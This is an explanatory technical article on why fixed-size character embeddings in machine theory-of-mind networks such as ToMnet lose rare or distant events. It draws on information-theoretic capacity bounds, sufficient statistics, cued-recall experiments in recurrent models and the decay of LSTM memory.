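# Why Fixed-Size Character Embeddings Forget Distant History, and How Key-Value Episodic Memory Retrieves Rare Events

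## What is a character embedding, and what is it for?

A character embedding is a short, fixed-length list of numbers that summarises how a particular agent tends to behave. A neural network computes it from examples of the agent's past behaviour and uses it to predict what the agent will do next. The idea belongs to machine theory of mind, a branch of artificial intelligence named after the psychological term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people.

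In machine learning, an embedding is a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions that represents something more complicated, such as a word, a film or a customer. Training arranges the points so that things the network should treat alike lie close together. Nobody chooses in advance what each coordinate means, and the meaning is often unclear even after training. Two-dimensional embeddings can still be plotted, and in a plot of character embeddings, agents with similar habits appear in the same region.

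Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced the character embedding in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) as one part of a network they named ToMnet. Researchers still build on ToMnet. For example, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network of the same type that infers what a partner in the cooking game Overcooked intends to do, such as fetch an onion.

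### The observer's task

ToMnet, the observer, watches another agent, the actor, and predicts its behaviour. Each actor navigates a maze of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step, the actor moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Walking onto an object "consumes" it and ends the episode. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

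For each prediction, the observer receives some past trajectories of a single actor, sometimes with the start of a new trajectory in a different maze. It has to predict the actor's next action, the object the actor will eventually consume, and the squares the actor will visit on the way. The observer sees the whole maze, even when the actor sees only a few squares around itself. It does not see the actor's rewards, its decision rule, or any label identifying the actor.

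The forecast of future squares takes the form of a successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 for reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the expected, discounted number of future visits to a state s′ by an agent that starts in state s:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

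The term 1(…) equals one when the agent is in s′ at that moment and zero otherwise. The discount γ, a number between zero and one, makes later visits count for less. ToMnet's training target is a simpler version that weights each square the actor actually visited by γ to the power of the number of steps taken to reach it, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If an actor passes through squares A, B and C and the episode ends there, a γ of 0.5 gives A 57% of the total, B 29% and C 14%. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to make this forecast at discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5, a square ten steps ahead has less than a thousandth of the present square's weight, so the forecast covers only the next few moves. At 0.99, the same square has about nine tenths of the present one's weight, and the forecast covers most of the episode.

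In older methods, a researcher could write down a model of a rational planner and search for the goals and beliefs that best explained an actor's observed moves. These methods are easy to interpret, but they need a hand-made model of the actor and can take a lot of computation. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted an observer that could characterize an unfamiliar actor quickly, so they treated the problem as meta-learning, or learning to learn. The observer is trained on a great many actors and has to predict each one from a handful of examples. It learns a procedure for characterizing new actors, and the character embedding is the output of that procedure.

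### Reading a trajectory with a recurrent network

ToMnet uses a recurrent network to turn trajectories of different lengths into embeddings with a fixed number of values. The network reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps an internal state of fixed size. At each step, it computes a new state from the old state and the current input, then discards both. After the last step, it retains only the final state.

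Early recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences, for a reason that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, laid out. A network learns from its errors by passing a correction signal backwards through the steps that led to them. Each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is typically 0.9, then after a hundred steps less than three hundred-thousandths of the signal remains, and the network learns next to nothing about events that far back. (If the factor is above one, the signal explodes instead.)

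Their remedy, the long short-term memory or LSTM, is a recurrent network built from memory cells. The content of a cell passes from one step to the next with a multiplier of exactly one:

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here s is the content of the cell, g is the new content that could be added, and i is the input gate, a learned value between zero and one that controls how much of the new content enters. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell. Later versions add a forget gate, which scales down the old content. Olah explains in *LSTM Neural Network Tutorial* that a gate lets nothing through at zero and everything through at one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that LSTMs could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but the state does not grow with the sequence, so an LSTM with 64 cells still has 64 after ten thousand steps.

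### Inside ToMnet

ToMnet consists of a character net, a mental-state net and a prediction net, and Rabinowitz and colleagues trained them together as one system.

The character net handles the past. For each past episode it runs every step through a convolutional network (the usual kind for images and grids), feeds the results in order to an LSTM, and converts the output into a short vector. It does this for each episode separately and then adds the vectors up:

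e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

In this formula, τⱼ is the j-th past trajectory, f is the character net with its trained weights, and N is the number of past episodes. Because the embedding is a sum, it has the same length whether N is one or a thousand, and the order of the episodes does not affect it. An actor with no past episodes gets a vector of zeros. The experiment on random actors departed from the formula by using an LSTM to read across the episodes, followed by an averaging step. Rabinowitz and colleagues report similar results in that experiment with many other designs.

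The sizes are small.

| Actors in the experiment | Past episodes | Seen of each episode | Numbers in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 to 10 | one state and one action | 2 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 | the whole trajectory | 2 or 8 |
| Goal-seeking, snapshots only | 0 to 10 | one state and one action | 2 |
| Goal-seeking, some of them greedy | 0 to 5 | whole trajectories | 2 or 8 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, including the false-belief tests | 4 | whole trajectories | 8 |

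For the last row, where the actors were neural networks, an episode could last up to 51 steps. The character net therefore had to reduce up to 204 steps of behaviour to eight numbers. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tried using two numbers for these actors, but training went badly.

The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding, and produces a mental-state embedding, which estimates what the actor is up to right now. This embedding is an 11 by 11 grid with 32 values per square, or 3,872 numbers in all. The observer therefore has far more room to represent the current episode than everything before it. The simpler experiments, which tested predictions only at the start of an episode, did not use the mental-state net.

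The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It has a shared trunk and a separate output for each forecast: a probability for each of the five actions, a probability for each object, and a map of future squares for each discount. Past episodes affect these forecasts only through the character embedding, so the prediction net cannot use any information about them that the character net leaves out of that vector.

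ToMnet also stores knowledge in its trained weights. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a "general theory of mind" and the embeddings an "agent-specific theory of mind", and liken the pair to a prior and a posterior in statistics, meaning what one expects before and after seeing the evidence. The weights capture what the actors in training have in common, such as avoiding walls, wanting objects and taking short routes, and they are learned from an enormous number of examples. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) relay a complaint by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see that many by that age. The embedding is computed from at most ten episodes, and its two or eight numbers have to hold whatever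 is peculiar to one actor and has not yet shown in the current episode.

### What ToMnet could predict

The simplest actors chose their moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. A typical actor makes the same move nearly every time at α = 0.01, but its moves are much more mixed at α = 3. In this toy problem, the best possible prediction has an exact formula. After N observed actions, of which n were "left", the probability that the next is "left" is (n + α) / (N + 5α). A single observed "left" should therefore raise the estimate from 20% to 96% when α = 0.01, but only to 25% when α = 3.

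ToMnet's predictions came close to these ideal values, and each trained observer did best on the population it was trained on. In the formula, α describes the population, so the weights can learn it, while n and N describe the individual, so the character embedding has to carry them.

Each of the next actors strongly preferred one of the four objects and planned the best route to it, given a small penalty per move. The observer could predict an actor's next action, the object it would take and its route in a new maze from one past trajectory. It could also make predictions from single state-action pairs, each from a different episode, and it improved as the number of pairs grew. It did better than chance even with no past behavior to observe, because any actor of this kind moves out of corners and takes the only object within reach when there is just one.

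In a harder variant, a fifth of the actors received a large penalty for each step, so they mostly went to the nearest object. One trajectory was often informative. If the actor had walked past nearby objects to reach a distant orange one, the observer predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the new maze. If the actor had instead taken the closest object, the observer predicted that it would do so again, whatever the colour.

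Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much each embedding helps an observer predict actors trained by deep reinforcement learning. Some of these actors were blind, some saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The observer's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actor's true next action, so lower is better. On actors absent from training, an observer with neither embedding scored 1.12, equivalent to a typical probability of about 33% for the true action. The character embedding alone brought the score to 0.86 (42%), the mental-state embedding alone to 0.98 (38%), and the two together to 0.73 (48%). The character embedding accounted for nearly all of the gain in predicting which object the actor would consume. The loss on that task fell from 0.36 to 0.16 with the character embedding alone and to 0.14 with both.

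They then shuffled the character embeddings among actors, so that the observer predicted one actor's move from another's record. The action score rose to 1.69. Guessing evenly among five actions would give 1.61, so using the wrong actor's embedding was worse than guessing. The prediction net evidently depends heavily on those eight numbers.

The best-known result concerns false beliefs, which are an actor's outdated beliefs about something that changed without the actor seeing it. Developmental psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to study whether children understand them. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Psychologists then ask the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally acts on what she believes, even though the child knows the marble is in the box.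 Children begin to understand this at around three or four.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version of the false-belief test. An actor sees the blue object it prefers, but must walk to a star-shaped subgoal before it can collect its full reward. When it steps on the star, the objects sometimes swap places. If the blue object was still within the actor's field of view, the actor sees the swap and becomes much less likely to turn back. If the object was too far away, the actor misses the swap and heads for the old location. The observer sees every swap, so it has to keep what it knows separate from what the actor knows.

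ToMnet predicted the right pattern, except that it gave distant, invisible swaps somewhat more influence over the actor than they really had. Surprisingly, the pattern looked the same when ToMnet had never encountered a swap in training. Whatever understanding this shows must therefore come from the general experience stored in its weights, gained by watching actors with limited sight. When the population contained actors with different fields of view, ToMnet also had to work out how far each one could see, which it could learn only from that actor's past behaviour.

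### The charge of forgetting

These are good results for such a small summary, but the experiments suited it. Each actor had a fixed character, with one favourite object, field of view and way of moving. Rabinowitz and colleagues also assumed that an actor carries no memory from one episode to the next, so a past episode could matter only as evidence of a stable trait. No test required the observer to recall a single event from long ago.

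Newer observers still summarise the past in much the same way. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, object that ToMnet's embeddings are opaque, and they train their own network to output an actor's desires and beliefs as explicit probabilities. But it also starts by pooling ten past trajectories of a simulated pedestrian into one fixed-size vector and five recent ones into another. Several of their models predicted a pedestrian's destination slightly worse when given the entire walk than when given 90% of it, even though the entire walk includes the destination. They attribute this to the encoder averaging over all the steps, which dilutes the one step that reveals the destination.

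Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) state this worry in general form in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, where they present ToMMY, an observer with a searchable store of past events. They write that ToMnet, by compressing an actor's entire history into one vector, "rapidly forgets information from the far past", and that this makes it hard to reason about rare and widely separated situations. These are two claims, one about age and one about rarity, and they need not both be true. ToMnet's formula sums the episodes and treats the oldest the same as the newest, so if old events do fade faster than recent ones, the summation cannot be the cause.

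## How much of a history can one vector hold, and when is that enough?

The vector encodes all of an actor's past episodes, old and recent, in the same few numbers. If two histories produce the same vector, an observer that has only that vector as information about the past must make the same predictions for both. A vector stored in b bits has 2^b possible values. If there are more possible histories than values, some histories must share a value, and no amount of training can enable the observer to distinguish them.

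### More histories than states

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this observation into a theorem about copying. It covers any model with a fixed-size state, a rule for updating the state as each symbol arrives, and a rule for producing output from it. The model reads a string of L symbols, each picked at random from an alphabet of D, and then has to write out the same string. If the state has |S| possible values, the probability of at least one mistake is

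error ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L

Once the string has ended, the model receives no further information about it, so its output depends only on its state at that moment. Each state leads to one output string, so the model can produce at most |S| different strings and get at most |S| of the D^L equally likely inputs right. If the state is more than one bit smaller than the string (L · log₂D bits), the model fails more than half the time. This limit holds regardless of how many trained weights the model has or how much time it spends on each update.

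The same count applies to ToMnet, although it adds up episodes instead of updating one state from start to finish. Its embedding for the deep reinforcement learning actors has eight numbers, or 256 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. Four past episodes of 30 steps contain 120 actions. A random choice among five actions carries log₂5, or about 2.32 bits, so the record of actions takes about 279 bits, 23 more than the embedding can hold. Each missing bit halves the share of histories the embedding can distinguish, so an observer could use it to reproduce at most one history in about 6.5 million.

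Thirty-two bits per number is also an overestimate of what the prediction net can use. Neural networks usually respond smoothly to their inputs, so two embeddings that differ only in the last few digits produce nearly identical predictions. Suppose the prediction net can reliably distinguish 32 levels of each number, which is 5 bits. The whole embedding then holds 40 bits, enough for about 17 random actions, or a little over half of one episode.

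Real actors are easier to store than random ones because the observer's weights already encode much of what any actor would do. Without either embedding, ToMnet scored 1.12, which converts to about 1.6 bits of surprise per action. If the observer still had the mazes, a good code would need roughly 194 bits for the 120 actions at that rate, which fits into 256 bits but not into 40.

Longer vectors can hold a surprising amount of text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training an input vector until a language model can reproduce a given text from it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The upper limit is the number of bits in the vector divided by the number of bits per token. For a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is about 3,900 tokens. The model could have guessed much of the text without the vector,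 so the study also measures how many bits the vector saves compared with the model's guesses alone.

A network with enough memory may not learn to use it. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has space for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet in their experiments, recurrent models needed about a hundred times as many examples as transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, keep a record of every token, so their memory grows with the text, as exact copying requires.

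### Being ready for any one question

An observer rarely has to replay a history. It has to answer one later question, such as whether the actor turned back the last time an object moved, without knowing beforehand which question will come. Computer scientists study this problem under the name of random access codes. Such a code packs m yes/no facts into n bits, and a reader can pick any one of the facts and recover it with probability at least p. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, proved that every such code needs

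n ≥ (1 − H(p)) · m bits, where H(p) = −p · log₂p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains when a yes/no answer is right with probability p. It is one for a coin toss and zero for a certain answer.

To see why the bound holds, suppose all m facts are random. A reader without the code then has m bits of uncertainty, and reading the code's n bits can remove at most n of them. If the reader can then answer each question correctly with probability p, at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain per fact, or H(p) · m in total. The code must therefore have removed at least (1 − H(p)) · m bits, so n must be at least that large.

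| Accuracy on any one fact | Bits needed for 500 facts | Most facts 40 bits can support | Most facts 256 bits can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 1,377 | 8,812 |
| 75% | 95 | 211 | 1,356 |
| 90% | 266 | 75 | 482 |
| 99% | 460 | 43 | 278 |
| 100% | 500 | 40 | 256 |

Storing 500 facts at 90% accuracy takes about 266 bits, slightly more than eight 32-bit numbers can hold. With 40 bits for all 500 facts, accuracy cannot rise above about 66%. Answering one question instead of all of them roughly halves the number of bits needed at 90% accuracy, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of facts.

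Ambainis and colleagues also constructed a code that comes close to the bound. It uses a collection of reference strings chosen so that every possible list of answers agrees with at least one of them in a large enough share of places. The code stores only which reference string is nearest, and random shuffling spreads the errors evenly over the facts. This beats the obvious method of storing some facts exactly and guessing the others. With 266 bits, the obvious method gets 266 facts right and half of the other 234, for an average of 77%, while the bound allows 90%. When all facts matter equally, then, the most economical memory is slightly unsure of every one of them. (When some questions come up much more often than others, it pays to spend the bits unevenly, at the expense of the rare ones.)

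Very small memories do worse than the formula suggests. Ambainis and colleagues showed that no ordinary code can store two facts in one bit and recover each of them more reliably than a random guess. A quantum bit can do it with 85% success, but *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* shows that the general bound applies even to quantum codes.

### What trained networks held in 2016

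These limits apply to the best possible code. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) measured how much the recurrent networks of the time actually remembered. Networks of many sizes received a random vector of 64 numbers and had to reproduce it some steps later. Those with at least 64 units per layer did so almost perfectly. Smaller ones made errors that matched the loss of one dimension for each unit short of 64. Error depended on size in the same way for all six designs tested, including the LSTM, so a trained network could hold about one real number from its past per unit.

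By this measure, a state of eight units holds eight numbers. The test was easy, though, because the network had to keep only one input, and no later events competed for space. Collins and colleagues also tuned their networks far more thoroughly than most researchers can, with hundreds to thousands of training runs for each design and size.

Their paper is better known for finding that a network can learn and store about 5 bits of information about its task in each trained weight. That figure does not measure the precision of the numbers in the state, and it is unrelated to the 5 bits assumed above for ToMnet's embedding.

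Collins and colleagues concluded that memory for past inputs did not limit recurrent networks in practice. When they trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, designs with the same number of weights performed almost equally well, even though the simpler designs had more units and therefore more room to store the past. This is good evidence about next-character prediction, but weaker evidence about an observer that may have to recall a detail from long ago, because predicting the next character seldom depends on one.

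### When a few totals are enough

Predicting ToMnet's random actors does not require a detailed history. The formula for an actor's next move uses only the number of times it took each of the five actions, so an observer that keeps those five counts can forget everything else and predict just as well.

Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) gives a definition that suits an observer: whatever you believed beforehand, you end up with the same beliefs about the unknown quantity whether you see the summary or the full data. The summary can be much smaller than the full data. Ten moves can form nearly ten million different sequences, which take 23 bits to tell apart, but only 1,001 different sets of counts, which take 10 bits. For a thousand moves, the sequences take 2,322 bits and the counts take 35 bits.

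Rabinowitz and colleagues found something close to this solution when they plotted ToMnet's two-number embeddings of random actors. The embeddings spread out in different directions according to each actor's most frequent action, although nobody had programmed ToMnet to count actions.

Counts work here because of the form of the probabilities. In what statisticians call an exponential family, the probability of an observation x, given the unknown parameters θ, can be written as

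f(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ) · T(x) − A(θ) )

T(x) is a fixed-length list of numbers computed from the observation, η turns the parameters into weights for that list, h depends only on the observation, and A depends only on the parameters. For several independent observations, the probabilities multiply, so the exponents add. The data then affect the estimate of θ only through the number of observations, N, and the sum T(x₁) + T(x₂) + … + T(x_N), which has the same length for ten observations as for ten million. For a random actor, T(x) has five entries, with a one for the action taken and zeros for the rest, so the sum counts how many times the actor took each action.

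ToMnet's usual character embedding is a sum of this kind, with one term per episode. If an actor's episodes were independent draws from an exponential family, and the character net learned the sufficient statistic T, the sum would keep all the information the episodes contain about the actor's character.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem shows that, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic of fixed size. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) lists the Bernoulli, binomial, Poisson and normal distributions among these families. For any other family under these conditions, a sufficient summary has to grow with the data. Suppose an actor pauses before each move, briefly when it has a plan and longer when it has none, and the pauses follow a mixture of two bell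 curves with unknown centres. No fixed set of totals captures everything the pauses reveal about those centres, because the best guess about which curve produced one pause depends on all the others.

Darmois published a version of the theorem in 1935, a year before Pitman and Koopman. The theorem requires that the range of possible observations not depend on the unknown parameter, a condition that *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out is missing from the version in Jeffreys's book. For example, if an actor is equally likely to wander any distance up to some unknown limit, the longest distance seen so far is a sufficient statistic, even though the family is not exponential. The theorem also assumes independent observations from one unchanging source, so it does not directly apply to actors that learn or change their minds.

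In a maze world, a fixed-size summary can also be too large to be practical. There are finitely many possible trajectories, so a table with one count for each would always be sufficient if episodes were independent. But 30 steps with five actions allow about 10^21 action sequences, even before counting the different mazes. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) calls a fixed sufficient statistic a "demanding, global requirement" that few families meet.

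Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the question. The five counts are enough to make the best forecast of a random actor's next move, but they don't record what the actor did in the third episode.

The theorem requires a summary that loses nothing, which is more than most observers need. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby measured how much of the past is useful with predictive information, the number of bits that the past of a series gives about its future. As the past gets longer, predictive information can level off, when only the recent past matters. It can also grow with the logarithm of time, when there is a model with a fixed number of unknown parameters to learn, or faster, as a power of time, when no finite list of parameters describes the source.

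In the logarithmic case, *Predictive Information* gives the amount of information useful for prediction as (K/2) · ln N nats, where K is the number of unknown parameters, N is the number of observations, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A random actor has four unknown parameters, because its five probabilities must add up to one. Doubling its history adds two bits of useful information, and going from a thousand moves to a million adds about 20. The complete record grows by up to 2.32 bits with every move. *Thinking about the brain* concludes more generally that the share of past information that is useful for prediction shrinks towards zero.

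The best theoretical case for a character embedding is that almost everything in a long history is redundant when the actor has only a few stable traits. The case is weaker for an actor that behaves differently in every new situation, since there is always more to learn about it. Predictive information is also an average, so a past event that would settle only one in a thousand future questions adds very little to it.

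### When the question comes first

If an observer knows in advance which of 500 yes/no facts will matter, it needs to store one bit instead of 266. Someone asked after a drive how many of the passing cars were red will probably have no idea, but could easily have counted them if asked beforehand. *When Less Memory Helps* (Park and Yang, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether advance notice changes what a recurrent language model keeps.

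The model reads a list of short fictional biographies, each with details such as a birth date, a nationality and a phone number, and then has to supply one detail about one person. Before the list, the prompt may contain a cue about who that person will be. The cue can be a full name, an exact detail from the biography, initials, or something vague such as a decade of birth. It can also specify which kind of detail the model will have to supply, or instruct the model to ignore somebody.

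Most of the recurrent models made little or no use of the cue. At 16 biographies, it changed recall by no more than a few percentage points for DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, GLA and RetNet, all with about 1.3 billion weights. These models had plenty of room to improve, since they recalled only 5% to 10% of the details without the cue. The exception was RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose state consists of matrices. A full name raised its recall by as much as 18 points in a version with 2.9 billion weights and 52 points in one with 13.3 billion.

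Even RWKV-7 mostly matched strings of text. In the largest version, giving a full name or an exact detail improved recall, but giving initials, a decade of birth or the kind of detail did not. An instruction to remember a person raised recall of that person by 46 points, and an instruction to ignore the person also raised it, by 35.

Park and Yang then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on 12,000 lists with truthful cues. With 256 biographies and the person's name as the cue, RWKV-7's recall rose from 8% to 97%. Without a cue, its recall at 64 biographies rose from 13% to 84%. Gated DeltaNet improved almost only when it had a cue. It recalled 84% to 93% with a name on lists of up to 256 biographies, but only 12% to 17% without one.

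Understanding improved less than recall. RWKV-7 learned to make some use of initials and vague descriptions, and in its largest version, an instruction to ignore someone no longer improved recall of that person. For Gated DeltaNet, the same instruction still raised recall by 58 points. No model learned to use advance notice of the kind of detail, although a sixth of the training cues included it. Park and Yang did not check whether the fine-tuned models stored different things or only got better at reading the same state.

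A closer study used small models trained from scratch on an artificial version of the task. Each record pairs a random key (the label by which the model must find it) with one of 256 random values, and the cue names a key that the model will be asked about later. In lists of 1,024 records, a four-layer RWKV-7 with 16,384 numbers in its state recalled 95% of the cued records but only 7.5% of the others. A transformer, which can look back at every record, recalled everything on lists up to its training length without needing the cue.

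The cue mattered more when the network had less room to store the records. With 128 records, it made a difference of 77 points at width 128, 28 points at width 256, and almost nothing at width 512, where the state could hold most of the records. A network that never ran out of space in training hardly learned to use the cue. At width 512, the cue made a difference of at most 4 points after training on lists of up to 512 records, compared with 79 points after training on lists of up to 1,024.

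Park and Yang also located the cue inside the network. They ran the same list with and without a cue, then copied the first layer's state from just after the cue into the run without one. This restored recall of the cued record, while copying the higher layers' states had no effect. The first layer evidently holds the cue, and the layers above use it to select what to store. With equal state sizes and three training runs per design, RWKV-7 learned this behaviour every time and DeltaNet twice, while Gated DeltaNet needed longer training, or to start on shorter lists, to learn it reliably.

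The uncued result also shows that a trained network can lose records well before it reaches the counting limit. A list of 1,024 records, with 4,096 possible keys and 256 possible values, contains less than 12,000 bits. A state of 16,384 numbers could hold that with less than one bit per number, yet the network lost more than nine tenths of the uncued records.

ToMnet's character net always has to support the same few forecasts, so during training it can learn to keep the information they need. To forecast which object an actor will consume, it mainly needs to keep the actor's favourite object and how far the actor will go to get it. This works as long as no other kind of forecast is needed.

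### When the pattern matters more than the record

The second half of Park and Yang's study shows how a shortage of memory can improve predictions. They gave small networks a shuffled list of the positions and values of randomly chosen pixels from a handwritten digit, and trained them to answer questions about only those pixels. A network could therefore answer every training question perfectly by storing the list. Afterwards, they asked the networks about pixels that were not on the list.

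Scores here average accuracy on ink and accuracy on background. On the listed pixels, RWKV-7 scored 0.97 and a transformer with the same number of weights scored 1.00. On the missing pixels, RWKV-7 scored 0.86, while the transformer scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, because it answered "background" nearly every time. The transformer could store up to 3.2 million numbers about the list and looked up the answers. RWKV-7 could store only 9,216, and the easiest way to fit the pixels into them was apparently to learn what digits look like.

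RWKV-7's output depended on the pixels it was given, not just on what an average digit looks like. When Park and Yang gave it pixels from a different digit with a similar amount of ink, its score on the original fell to 0.64. On handwritten letters, which it had not been trained on, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a guess based on where digits usually have ink.

A further experiment varied both the size of the state and the precision of the cue. The networks first received a cue that indicated, more or less precisely, which reading they would have to recall, and then 192 readings from a blurred picture of a letter. With a vague cue, a state of only 256 numbers reconstructed the unseen parts of the letter better than larger states did, and better than simple interpolation from the nearest readings. A separate network trained to recognize letters could identify 97% of the results. With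 a precise cue, that figure fell to 11%. A precise cue lets the network save space by storing only the readings near the one it will have to recall, so it never has to learn the whole letter.

Transformers can also show this effect. Park and Yang tested transformers on a task where three hidden numbers determined all the values. Those limited to a short window of recent tokens filled in missing values better than those with full memory. When the values were pure noise, neither kind could fill them in, so a small memory can force a network to find structure only if the data have some.

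The paper calls its finding a "controlled existence result", and the comparison is narrow. Given 16 labelled examples of each digit, a network that received the pixels as an image instead of a list classified digits with a score of 0.79, against 0.47 for RWKV-7. Still, the digit task resembles the observer's. Several trajectories give partial evidence of an actor's character, as scattered pixels do of a digit. An observer that recognizes from them that the actor prefers blue objects can make predictions in mazes it has never seen, which a perfect record of old moves would not make possible by itself.

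### Charging the embedding for its information

Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet predicted well from eight-number embeddings of deep reinforcement learning actors, but they could see hardly any structure when they plotted the embeddings. They suspected that the deep prediction net could use almost any arrangement of embeddings, and that training therefore didn't favor a tidy one.

They therefore added a variational information bottleneck, a method that charges a network for the information it passes on. The character net no longer outputs eight exact numbers. It outputs eight bell curves, each with a mean and a spread, and the prediction net receives a random draw from each. Training then minimises

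prediction loss + β · KL( q ‖ p )

where q is the set of bell curves for this actor and p is a standard set, with mean zero and spread one, that is the same for every actor. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from p. A curve identical to the standard one reveals nothing about the actor and costs nothing. To convey something, the character net has to shift a curve or narrow it, and it pays for doing so at the rate β. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β gradually from zero to 0.01, and applied the same charge to the mental-state embedding.

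The embedding became readable. Two of its eight dimensions separated the three kinds of actor (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), and two more showed which object the actor preferred. These last two stayed at the standard curve for blind actors, whose behaviour doesn't reveal their favourite object. The plots also showed something the researchers had not known, that the sighted actors without memory fell into two groups, one following walls on the right and the other on the left.

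The remaining four dimensions stayed at the standard curve for every actor, so half of the vector carried no information. These actors had little character to record, since three kinds of actor and four favourite objects make only twelve combinations, which take less than 4 bits to tell apart. Even identifying each of the 120 actors in the training set would take only 7 bits.

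## Why are the oldest and rarest events lost first?

A vector's capacity limits how much it can hold, but four separate mechanisms determine which events are lost in an observer like ToMnet. Two of them affect old events. Within an episode, the recurrent network's trace of an early step fades, and training may fail to teach the network to preserve it. The other two affect rare events, whatever their age. Adding up the results across episodes dilutes anything that happened only once, and keeping a detail that seldom matters does little to reduce the training loss.

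### Decay within an episode

The simplest recurrent network has a single number h as its state and updates it at every step:

h_t = λ · h_{t−1} + x_t

Here x_t is the current input and λ is a multiplier between zero and one. Substituting the equation into itself gives

h_t = x_t + λ · x_{t−1} + λ² · x_{t−2} + λ³ · x_{t−3} + …

An event k steps old therefore has weight λ^k. At λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.60 after 10 steps, 0.08 after 50 and 0.006 after 100.

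A small weight is a problem because h also contains every other input. If h contained only the one event, a later part of the network could scale it up again. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, analyse this equation and show that, for independent inputs with a variance of one, the variance of h settles at 1/(1 − λ²). At λ = 0.95 that is about 10.3, so h typically fluctuates by its square root, about 3.2. An event of size one from 100 steps ago contributes only 0.006. The fluctuation is larger still if neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as the steps of a walk do. For example, it is about 5.4 if the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further step.

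Raising λ helps only up to a point, because a network that forgets slowly also holds on to more noise.

| λ | Weight of an event 100 steps old | Typical size of everything else | Event as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 5% |
| 0.995 | 0.61 | 10.0 | 6% |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 22.4 | 4% |

The best multiplier for an event k steps old satisfies λ² = k/(k+1), so λ is about 0.995 for an event 100 steps old. Even with this multiplier, the event is only 6% as large as the noise. To do better, the network has to keep noise from entering the embedding.

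LSTM gates can do this, with the forget gate replacing λ. A cell can hold the event with hardly any noise if it opens its input gate for the event, closes it afterwards and keeps its forget gate near one. But the network has to identify the event as important when it happens.

The forget gate also has to be very close to one. According to Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, a gate near 1 − 1/T keeps information for roughly T steps. The gate's usual value depends on a learned constant called its bias, b. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, give the forgetting time, after which the content has shrunk to about 37%, as

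T = 1 / ln(1 + e^(−b))

Researchers commonly start training with a forget-gate bias of 1 or 2, which corresponds to forgetting times of about 3 and 8 steps. Over 50 steps, about the length of ToMnet's longest episodes, a cell with a bias of 1 keeps less than a millionth of its content, and one with a bias of 2 keeps 0.2%. A forget gate at 0.99 would keep 61%, but training would have to raise the bias to about 4.6 to reach that value. Tallec and Ollivier instead start the cells with a range of forgetting times, up to the longest the task is likely to need. This made LSTMs much better at recalling a short string after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps.

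Forget gates slow the decay but don't stop it, because the function that produces them approaches one but never reaches it. If every forget gate stays at or below some value a < 1, an event's direct trace in the cell has a weight of at most a^k after k steps. *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that an LSTM under a condition of this kind forgets exponentially fast. The theorem covers a network that receives only its own previous outputs plus noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to an observer watching an actor. Exponential forgetting can also be very slow, since a gate of 0.999 keeps 95% of the trace after 50 steps, though less than 0.01% after 10,000.

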